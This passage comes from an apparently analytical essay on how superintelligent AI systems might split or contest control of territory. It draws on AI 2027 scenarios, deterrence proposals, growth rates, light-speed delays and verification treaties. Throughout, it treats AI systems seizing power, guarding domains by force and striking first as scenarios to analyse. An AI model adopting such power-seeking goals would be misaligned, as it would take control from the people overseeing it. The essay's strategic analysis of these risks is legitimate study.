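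*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* also describes a partial merger. Before the three-way split, Agent-4 and the Chinese system run hundreds of thousands of copies of each other's models throughout the same company, so that neither can seize power alone. This is almost the opposite of dividing spheres of influence, because the two stay loyal out of need for each other, whereas self-sufficient neighbours lose less by fighting.

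### Attack, defence and distance

How long separate domains last depends partly on whether they are easier to attack or to defend. Michael Thiessen thinks attackers will have the advantage. *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* gives the example of an AI guarding a house, which can't just wait to be attacked because another AI could cut off the power or destroy its processor from a distance. To be safe, it would have to watch and control a much larger area, possibly the whole world. If every AI reasoned this way, the domains they needed for safety would overlap, so no division of territory could keep them all safe.

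A guard with backup copies and its own power supply would need much less control over its surroundings than one without them, and the ability to retaliate can protect what physical barriers can't. Nobody knows how these advantages would balance between superintelligences, but their effect on a division is easier to work out.

In the sequel, Deep-2 has a 50% share and the other two have 25% each. If strength is proportional to territory, Deep-2 is twice as strong as either of the others. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, Deep-2 cannot conquer either of them by itself. It would need the help of one to conquer the other, and the helper would then be alone with a stronger neighbour. If an attacker only needs to be stronger than the defender, Deep-2 can conquer both in turn unless they defend each other.

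Distance gives defenders some warning of an attack, but the warning shrinks as the attacker's speed approaches that of light. *AI 2027* puts Alpha Centauri four light years away. A fleet that left there at half the speed of light would take eight years to reach the Solar System, and light from its departure would arrive four years before it did. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning would be about two weeks.

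Distance also slows retaliation. Someone on Earth would learn of a breach near Alpha Centauri after four years and could not respond there for at least four more. A party that values next year's gains at 90% of this year's would value gains eight years away at 43%. In the earlier example, that would sustain the division between firms with unequal costs, which required 36%, but not the division between equal firms, which required 69%. At the edge of the galaxy, 25,000 light years away, even the division between unequal firms would require a party to value each year at about 99.998% of the one before. A system that never ages might be that patient. It could also station forces near the border, but after thousands of years apart, their goals might differ from its own.

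### Unequal growth

A border that matches the balance of power today may not match it later. *AI 2027* estimates that a robot economy could double in about a year. If two systems start with equal economies, and one doubles every 12 months while the other doubles every 18, the faster-growing economy will be three times as large in less than five years. At that point, even the three-to-one advantage for defenders would no longer protect the slower-growing system.

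The slower neighbour can foresee this, which gives it the reason to fight early that Fearon identified in his work on rising powers. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues that even the expectation of a takeover is dangerous, because any military that believes one is coming has a reason to strike first. The danger exists even if the AI isn't planning a takeover or capable of one, as long as somebody with nuclear weapons believes it is planning one.

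*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This regime is incompatible with a strict promise not to interfere, since sabotage is interference. A narrower promise could work, under which each side runs its own territory as it likes but may not grow so fast that it could conquer the others. The sides would need to agree on that limit, and a rival that mistook ordinary growth for a bid for dominance might still sabotage a side that had stayed within it.

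Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later plan from the *AI 2027* team, in which the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway growth in AI capabilities, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of safety work. Companies in several countries would advance slowly alongside one another, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Gradual progress would give each side time to notice that it was falling behind and to renegotiate before it had to choose between fighting and giving in.

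Verification requires each side to admit the other's inspectors. In the sequel, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity for the first months, foreign inspectors work inside the data centres that stay open, and intelligence agencies search for hidden chips. The arrangement could fail if secret computing exceeded about 5% of the total. If two AI systems merely left each other alone, without a treaty or inspectors, neither could know whether the other was staying below such a limit.
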